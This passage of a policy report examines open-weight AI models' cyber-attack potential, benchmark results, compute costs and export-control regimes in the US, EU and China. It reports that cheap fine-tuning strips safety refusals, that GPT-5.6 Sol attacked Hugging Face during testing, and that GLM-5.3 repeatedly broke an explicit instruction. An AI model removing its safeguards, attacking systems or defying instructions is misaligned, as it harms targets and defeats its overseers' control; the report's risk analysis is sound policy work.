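### Misuse outside the laboratory

Confirmed attacks with open models are hard to find, though hackers are interested in using the models. About a week after GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Jason Baker, the GuidePoint Security consultant who described these discussions, also said that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks was still poor.

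In late 2026 attackers used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The Jakarta Post mentions these attacks but does not identify the models. The best-documented case of the year involved closed models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing them. Nobody had stolen or downloaded those weights, so keeping a model closed does not by itself prevent harm.

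The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that open models are safe, because misuse of a hosted model is much easier to discover. The provider has the prompts, the answers, the account and often a payment record, so it can notice when one customer asks for help with twenty break-ins and publish what it finds.

When someone runs a model at home, those records exist only on that person's computer. The victim sees an email or a malicious program, with no label naming the model that wrote it. Investigators might learn more by seizing the computer or finding a leaked conversation. If the attacker rented processors, the cloud company knows who paid for them but usually not what the model wrote. Published cases will therefore involve closed models more often, even if criminals use open ones just as much.

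The quality of what attackers produce is better evidence, because victims and security companies see it regardless of which model wrote it. Baker's remark, made before the release of K3 and GLM-5.3, suggests that most attackers were not yet getting good results in June.

### What defenders and researchers gain

Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself during the July attack. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that the company had first tried American frontier models, and argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left it with only those. Hugging Face later published a timeline of the attack, with about 17,600 actions across its cloud systems, internal networks and source code, according to PentesterLab (2026), a security training company.

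A defender responding to an attack has to ask about malicious code and stolen passwords, and a closed model's filter may not be able to distinguish those requests from an attacker's. An open model running on the defender's own machines has no such filter, and no provider can suspend the defender's account during the attack, but these same properties make the model useful to attackers.

Privacy is another reason for defenders to use open models. Security teams work with logs, private source code and reports of unfixed flaws, which they often can't send to an outside company. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a team running its own model must supply its own access controls and monitoring. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit instruction not to reproduce code from memory, which suggests that a security team would be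 unwise to let it act on a live network without checks.

PentesterLab reports that the company Winfunc used the open models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in NGINX, a program that runs many of the world's websites. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 alongside OpenVuln, a tool that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026).

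Sorting the results is often more work than producing them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites research in which AI systems caused 759 crashes in tested programs. Only nine turned out to be previously unknown flaws, and someone had to check the rest. An attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works, but defenders have to keep sorting. A large company can pay people to do this, while a volunteer who maintains a small program may only receive more reports than before.

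Some safety research is possible only with access to a model's weights. This includes part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. It also includes the experiments on filtered training data in the previous section, because the researchers had to retrain the models.

Public weights also make independent testing easier. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on K3 before its release because of how it was hosted, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. Irregular ran the model itself and chose its own tests. Outsiders can repeat these tests on exactly the same model years later.

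### How the risk varies with size

Size alone is a poor guide to hacking ability. CAISI tested several open models in 2025 on Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, and CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real software:

| Model | Total parameters | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 671B | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 671B | 35.5% | 36.0% |
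| GPT-OSS, August 2025 | 117B | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 1T | 40.0% | 50.5% |

R1's score on Cybench doubled in four months while the model stayed the same size. GPT-OSS (presumably the larger version) then beat both versions of R1 with about a sixth of the parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking, more than eight times as large as GPT-OSS, did better on one test and worse on the other. In 2026, GLM-5.3 also improved without getting larger. According to noze, Z.ai says that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training.

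R1 also shows how much the choice of test matters, because a model that can describe an attack can't necessarily carry one out. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the model answered over 90 per cent of questions correctly in a demanding test of offensive cyber knowledge, but solved only one in six of the Cybench puzzles.

Even so, the most worrying results all come from models that don't fit on an ordinary computer. The memory figures below assume about 4.25 bits per weight, except the figure for K3, which is its published size.

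| Model | Memory for the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62 GB | No complete attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 170 GB | A working attack built from two known flaws, with some human help |
| GLM-5.3 | about 395 GB | Three of 13 long scenarios completed at least once |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | One complete attack on The Last Ones in ten attempts |

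The GLM-5.3-Flash row is the most important one for judging whether size will keep dangerous abilities out of reach. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's test, it worked for eight hours, needed 20 minutes of an expert's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The flaws were already public, and users who had installed the patches would presumably have been safe. But the test suggests that the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attack on unpatched users could shrink to a day.

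Renting is cheap enough that the need for a server stops few people who have the skill to direct an attack. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for GLM-5.3 at this precision, and would cost $16 an hour at the price Hyperstack charges for its K3 cluster. Someone willing to send prompts to a hosting company doesn't need to rent a server. An attempt on AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

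A server matters more to someone who wants both a capable model and complete privacy. If an attack requires generating a million tokens, a compressed K3 on eight H200s would take about five hours at the 57 tokens per second that QuantTrio measured. A workstation running a compressed trillion-parameter model at 1.5 tokens per second would take almost eight days, which is slow enough to discourage casual use but not a patient attacker.

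Models that run on a laptop or a Raspberry Pi add little to attacks of this kind. They are more relevant to fraud, which depends on plausible writing and requires few obscure facts. WIRED's *5 AI Models Tried to Scam Me* describes a scam message that praised the reporter's newsletter, mentioned an article he had written and invited him to test a robotics project early. A human scammer would have needed to do some research to write it.

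A Raspberry Pi that generates nine tokens per second could write about 5,000 messages of 150 tokens in a day. The added risk is much smaller than one might expect from that volume, because fraudsters could already send millions of identical messages without a model, and cheap hosted models write better than anything that fits on a Pi. Email filters, blocked accounts and banks' payment checks also limit how many messages reach victims and how many victims lose money.

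A small local model helps a fraudster mainly after someone replies to a scam message. Answering replies takes time, which used to limit how many victims one person could deceive at once. A model can keep up hundreds of conversations in several languages, and when it runs on the fraudster's own computer, no provider can notice that they all lead to the same request for money.

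## What governments and developers can still control

A developer cannot stop a fraudster from running a small model at home, but the suppliers of the processors that trained it, the people who decided to publish it and the website that hosted the file all had some control earlier. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right points. The table shows how far this holds for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and for BitNet, the 2-billion-parameter model that runs on a Raspberry Pi.

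| Point of control | Who controls it | Kimi K3 | BitNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments | Thousands of processors for months | 100 processors for a month |
| Decision to release | The developer and its government | Complete until publication | Complete until publication |
| Hosting of files | Sites such as Hugging Face | A 1.56 TB file, awkward to pass on | A 1.2 GB file, easy to pass on |
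| Running the model | Cloud and hosting companies | Almost every user needs one | No user needs one |
| End use | Police, courts, possible victims | Mostly after the harm | Mostly after the harm |

### Chips and training

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) recounts that the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Moonshot AI still trained K3 under these restrictions. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites a report that the company has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

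A rough calculation shows how few chips a training run needs. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies that it learned from about 30 trillion tokens. If K3 did too, its training took:

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion = 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

Training K3 would take 54 days on 20,000 processors, each performing 200 trillion operations per second. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 5,300 to 6,400 processors, enough to train K3 in about six months.

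Chip controls can still slow down a developer that has enough processors for its final training run, because it also needs them for experiments and to serve customers. But the controls have almost no effect on small models. Training BitNet took 4.8 × 10²² operations, or about 67,000 hours on one H100, which would cost roughly $130,000 to rent. A rule strict enough to cover a training run of that size would also cover a great deal of ordinary university research.

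Cloud companies can notice large training jobs. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes US guidance that helps them spot one suspicious pattern, in which the American subsidiary of a foreign company has an advanced model trained in the United States and then receives the weights.

### Publishing and hosting the files

No one can block all access to a model once its weights are published. A government can still restrict a closed model after release, as the United States did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make either model available to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards,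 while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The government could not shut down K3 this way, because copies of it are on other people's machines.

A hosting site can delete a model or ask who is downloading it. This delays people who want a large model more than people who want a small one. At one gigabit per second, K3 takes about three and a half hours to download and BitNet about ten seconds. After a deletion, someone could email a link to a private copy of BitNet or hand over the model on a memory card.

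People upload many modified models to public hosting sites, which can also remove copies advertised as having no refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that people often upload derivatives without the original model's restrictions. Researchers have developed watermarks and fingerprints that help trace a modified model to its source, but a determined person can defeat them.

### Running the model

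How much control remains depends most on a model's size. K3 is so large that most people can use it only through a hosting company, which can check accounts and respond to a court order. A government can contact the seven hosts that OpenRouter listed on release day much more easily than it can supervise everyone who owns a small computer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

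But those companies need not be in the same country. Gomes cites 2024 research that found public cloud regions with suitable processors in 30 countries. If American hosts had to refuse K3, customers could use foreign ones, and an organisation with its own servers would not need a host.

A ban on dealing with a model's developer would affect models differently, depending on their licences. K3's licence requires large hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot AI. If the US government banned that agreement, those hosts could not lawfully sell access to the model. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, so hosts need no agreement with Z.ai. To stop them, the government would have to ban the model itself.

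### End users

Laws against fraud, hacking and weapons apply whatever software an offender uses, but police usually act after the harm. Governments can also restrict access to what attackers need and protect what they target. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. That check works equally well whether a customer got advice from K3, a model on a Raspberry Pi or a textbook. Faster security updates also help against hacking regardless of which model the attacker used.

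### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models, including foreign ones that offer models in the EU. Its thresholds depend mainly on the computation used in training:

- Above 10²³ operations, the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model that can generate language as general-purpose.
- Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this.

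Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they give the weights away.

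The table uses Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5 and the calculations above for BitNet and K3. Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, is built on K2.5, so its figure includes both K2.5's training and Cursor's own.

| Model | Training operations | Likely position under the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| BitNet | 4.8 × 10²² | Below both |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Kimi K3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |
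| Composer 2 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |

K2.5 has a trillion parameters but falls below the systemic-risk threshold because it uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model. K3 exceeds the threshold if it was trained on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Even below the threshold, K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption, because the guidelines do not accept a licence that requires some commercial users to obtain a separate one.

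Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Cursor used about three times the original's training computation, so it would count as a provider.

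The $70 job described earlier, which adapts K3 on 10,000 conversations, takes 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is a millionth of the suggested threshold, yet a job of that size could remove K3's refusals. Gomes calls this a blind spot, since the most dangerous modifications are often the cheapest. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because it would impose paperwork on thousands of harmless fine-tuners while people who strip safeguards on purpose would ignore it. The original developer therefore has to be responsible for testing, before release, whether such small jobs can remove a model's safeguards.

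The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply, takes a similar approach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the Code recognises how hard it is to monitor an open model after release and encourages safeguards and clear documentation beforehand.

### The United States

American export rules have treated open weights leniently. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release exempts more closed models. In June 2026 Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that the Trump administration was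 not enforcing these controls (ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*).

The administration came close to tougher measures after K3's launch in July. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese developers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to a New York Times account cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. At one point the White House favoured bans on specific models over a general ban, The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports. After Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, it set these ideas aside for now and turned to making American models more competitive.

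In August the White House also left open models out of its safety testing. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and on 4 August officials told companies how it would work. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed sources who said the review would not apply to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the review covers closed American models that achieve top results on cybersecurity tests, and that the government might still review an open model after a leap in ability. The White House had not published the framework at the time, so these details depend on people who attended or heard about the meeting.

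The exemption covers American open models as well as Chinese ones. But open weights did not become an official priority. Later that month, the White House left them off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

A future licensing system for weights could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that such a system should include free-speech protections either way.

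California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, has no exemption for open releases. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify the model. But K3 would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, so the law probably applies to few open models, if any, even among the largest.

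### China

China's government has more direct control over the largest open models, because Chinese companies release most of them. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of export controls. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the proposal would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

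China's AI export bans cover models trained on particularly sensitive national data and agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The licence requirement covers other large models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists three thresholds: 2 trillion parameters, 10²⁶ training operations, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings.

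In the earlier table of releases, only K3, K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 have at least 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but could still qualify through a ranking. A model small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi would be very unlikely to meet any of the thresholds.

News accounts differ on whether size alone would bring a model under China's planned export restrictions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a restriction on models that both have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Shivam lists models trained on such data and models above the thresholds as separate categories. If a model must meet both conditions, Moonshot AI might avoid the rule by not training on important data.

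The draft is more favourable to open releases than the thresholds suggest. It would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Users abroad could still use models through apps and hosted services. Running a covered model on foreign servers would count as an export, but it might get an automatic licence if the Chinese provider owned the servers.

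One part, which took effect immediately, requires exporters to register any of the 40 technologies before transferring them abroad, even if the transfer is already under way. This applies when a company licenses its technology abroad, among other cases. K3's public licence lets people in any country download the weights, so publishing such a model might require registration. ChinaTalk notes that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model.

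The ministry accepted comments until 15 November. Registration did not stop large releases in the meantime, as Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro on 4 November. This fits Thorbecke's view in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply but is not doing so. If Beijing did, people who had already downloaded K3 could keep using it but would not get its successors.

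### What developers can do before release

A developer can release a model in stages instead of publishing the weights at once. Z.ai first let selected security companies test GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights two weeks after the announcement. Until the weights are out, a developer can still correct the model or cancel the release, and defenders can look for software flaws that the model would help attackers find. But two weeks is short, because some security updates take months to reach users.

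Z.ai also helped to write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It uses three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards | Full weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | In stages, to approved users, or through a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspended |

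To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer judges the model's abilities by the worst case, which is what a well-funded attacker could get out of it by training it further. An open model therefore reaches the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, whose provider can watch for misuse. A model's zone can also change while the model stays the same. For example, an ability to find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have fixed most of them.

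Under the framework, developers should test an open model most when it is better than the best closed ones, and only lightly when it is well behind. The framework doesn't define "well behind" in months. Most estimates put open models four to seven months behind in hacking, so two careful developers could classify the same model differently. Developers also judge their own models, and the framework's example of good practice is Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3.

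Publishing test results lets outsiders check such judgements. OpenAI did this for GPT-OSS in 2025. The public evidence on some of the largest releases of 2026 is more mixed:

| Model | Public evidence about dangerous abilities |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | US government tests, published after the weights |
| GLM-5.2 | British and US government tests, published after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | British and US government cyber tests, published four days before the weights |
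| GLM-5.3 | Tests by selected partners before the weights, and by several organisations since |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The developer's claim that it left out offensive cyber material |

Governments and other outsiders ran all the tests in the table. That makes the results more credible than a developer's own, but outsiders may get limited access before a release, as they did with K3. A full safety report would also cover biology and explain how the results affected the decision to publish. Safety reporting was already uneven in 2025, when Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had published its latest open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

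### Should governments test open models?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to require safety reviews of the most advanced models, both open and closed. The case for including open models is strong because nobody can recall their weights, so testing before publication matters more for them than for closed models. The White House chose the opposite approach.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that the exemption was a mistake but opposes bans on open models. It argues that ordinary use of open or closed models creates foreseeable risks, which developers should have to reduce.

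Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would harm the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. That is a fair argument against writing particular benchmarks into law, but a less persuasive one against requiring tests, since the law could let experts update their contents. The tests of K3 also show that experts can examine a model before its weights are released.

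A harder problem is that a foreign developer could refuse testing. The US government could then forbid American hosts to offer the untested model, which would affect most American users of K3. The ban would not stop people from running a small model they had already downloaded.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that openness improves security because defenders can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on private data. In CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral similarly says that companies can use open models to build cyber defences for their own needs. Hugging Face's defence in July is a real example, but one case can't show whether defenders or attackers gain more overall. Huang's argument is also stronger against bans than against tests, because defenders would still get a model that passed.

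Each side has money at stake. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on the prices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies reportedly lobbied in private to restrict those models. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and Microsoft and Google sell access to such models. OpenAI also signed an open letter against regulating open weights, so its financial interests don't fully explain its position. These motives are a reason to check the factual claims, but they don't show which policy is right.

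Another objection is that restricting downloads doesn't address the real weakness, which is that fine-tuning can undo safety training. Gomes cites research in which ten harmful examples were enough to do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. Any company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model may face the same problem.

However, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service still has the weights, so it can inspect the training examples, watch how a customer uses the altered model, and close the account. Tse and colleagues describe these advantages but acknowledge that customers have used such services to override safeguards. A customer who needs one dangerous answer may get it before anyone notices, while someone who needs hundreds over several weeks is much more likely to be caught. Fine-tuning can override safeguards in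 downloaded weights too, but neither person would run this risk because the company can't monitor them.

Gomes also warns that restrictions push people towards foreign providers and unsupervised machines. The chip smuggling supports this. In one survey, 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people get around workplace rules, but it is weaker evidence because such tools are mostly hosted services. Just Security similarly argues that shutting down American open development would lead other countries to build on Chinese models.

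As an alternative, Gomes proposes controls in the hardware. Chips could keep a verifiable record of the jobs they run and limit large jobs that lack approval, under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such chips could eventually make it harder to run a modified K3 in secret. Processors already in use don't have these features. Covering BitNet would also require monitoring ordinary home computers, which would greatly reduce privacy.

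Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which developers release each model as openly as its demonstrated safety allows, and publish the weights only if they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. A 2-billion-parameter model would then not have to be treated like K3.

It is hard for a developer to demonstrate that an open-weight model is safe to release, because safeguards added after training rarely survive a determined attempt to remove them. The best evidence a developer could offer would show that the model isn't dangerous even without them. As models improve, fewer of the most capable ones will pass this test unless society's defences improve too. A company that withholds a model on these grounds achieves little if a competitor soon publishes an equally capable one, and Özcan and colleagues point out that no common standard prevents this.
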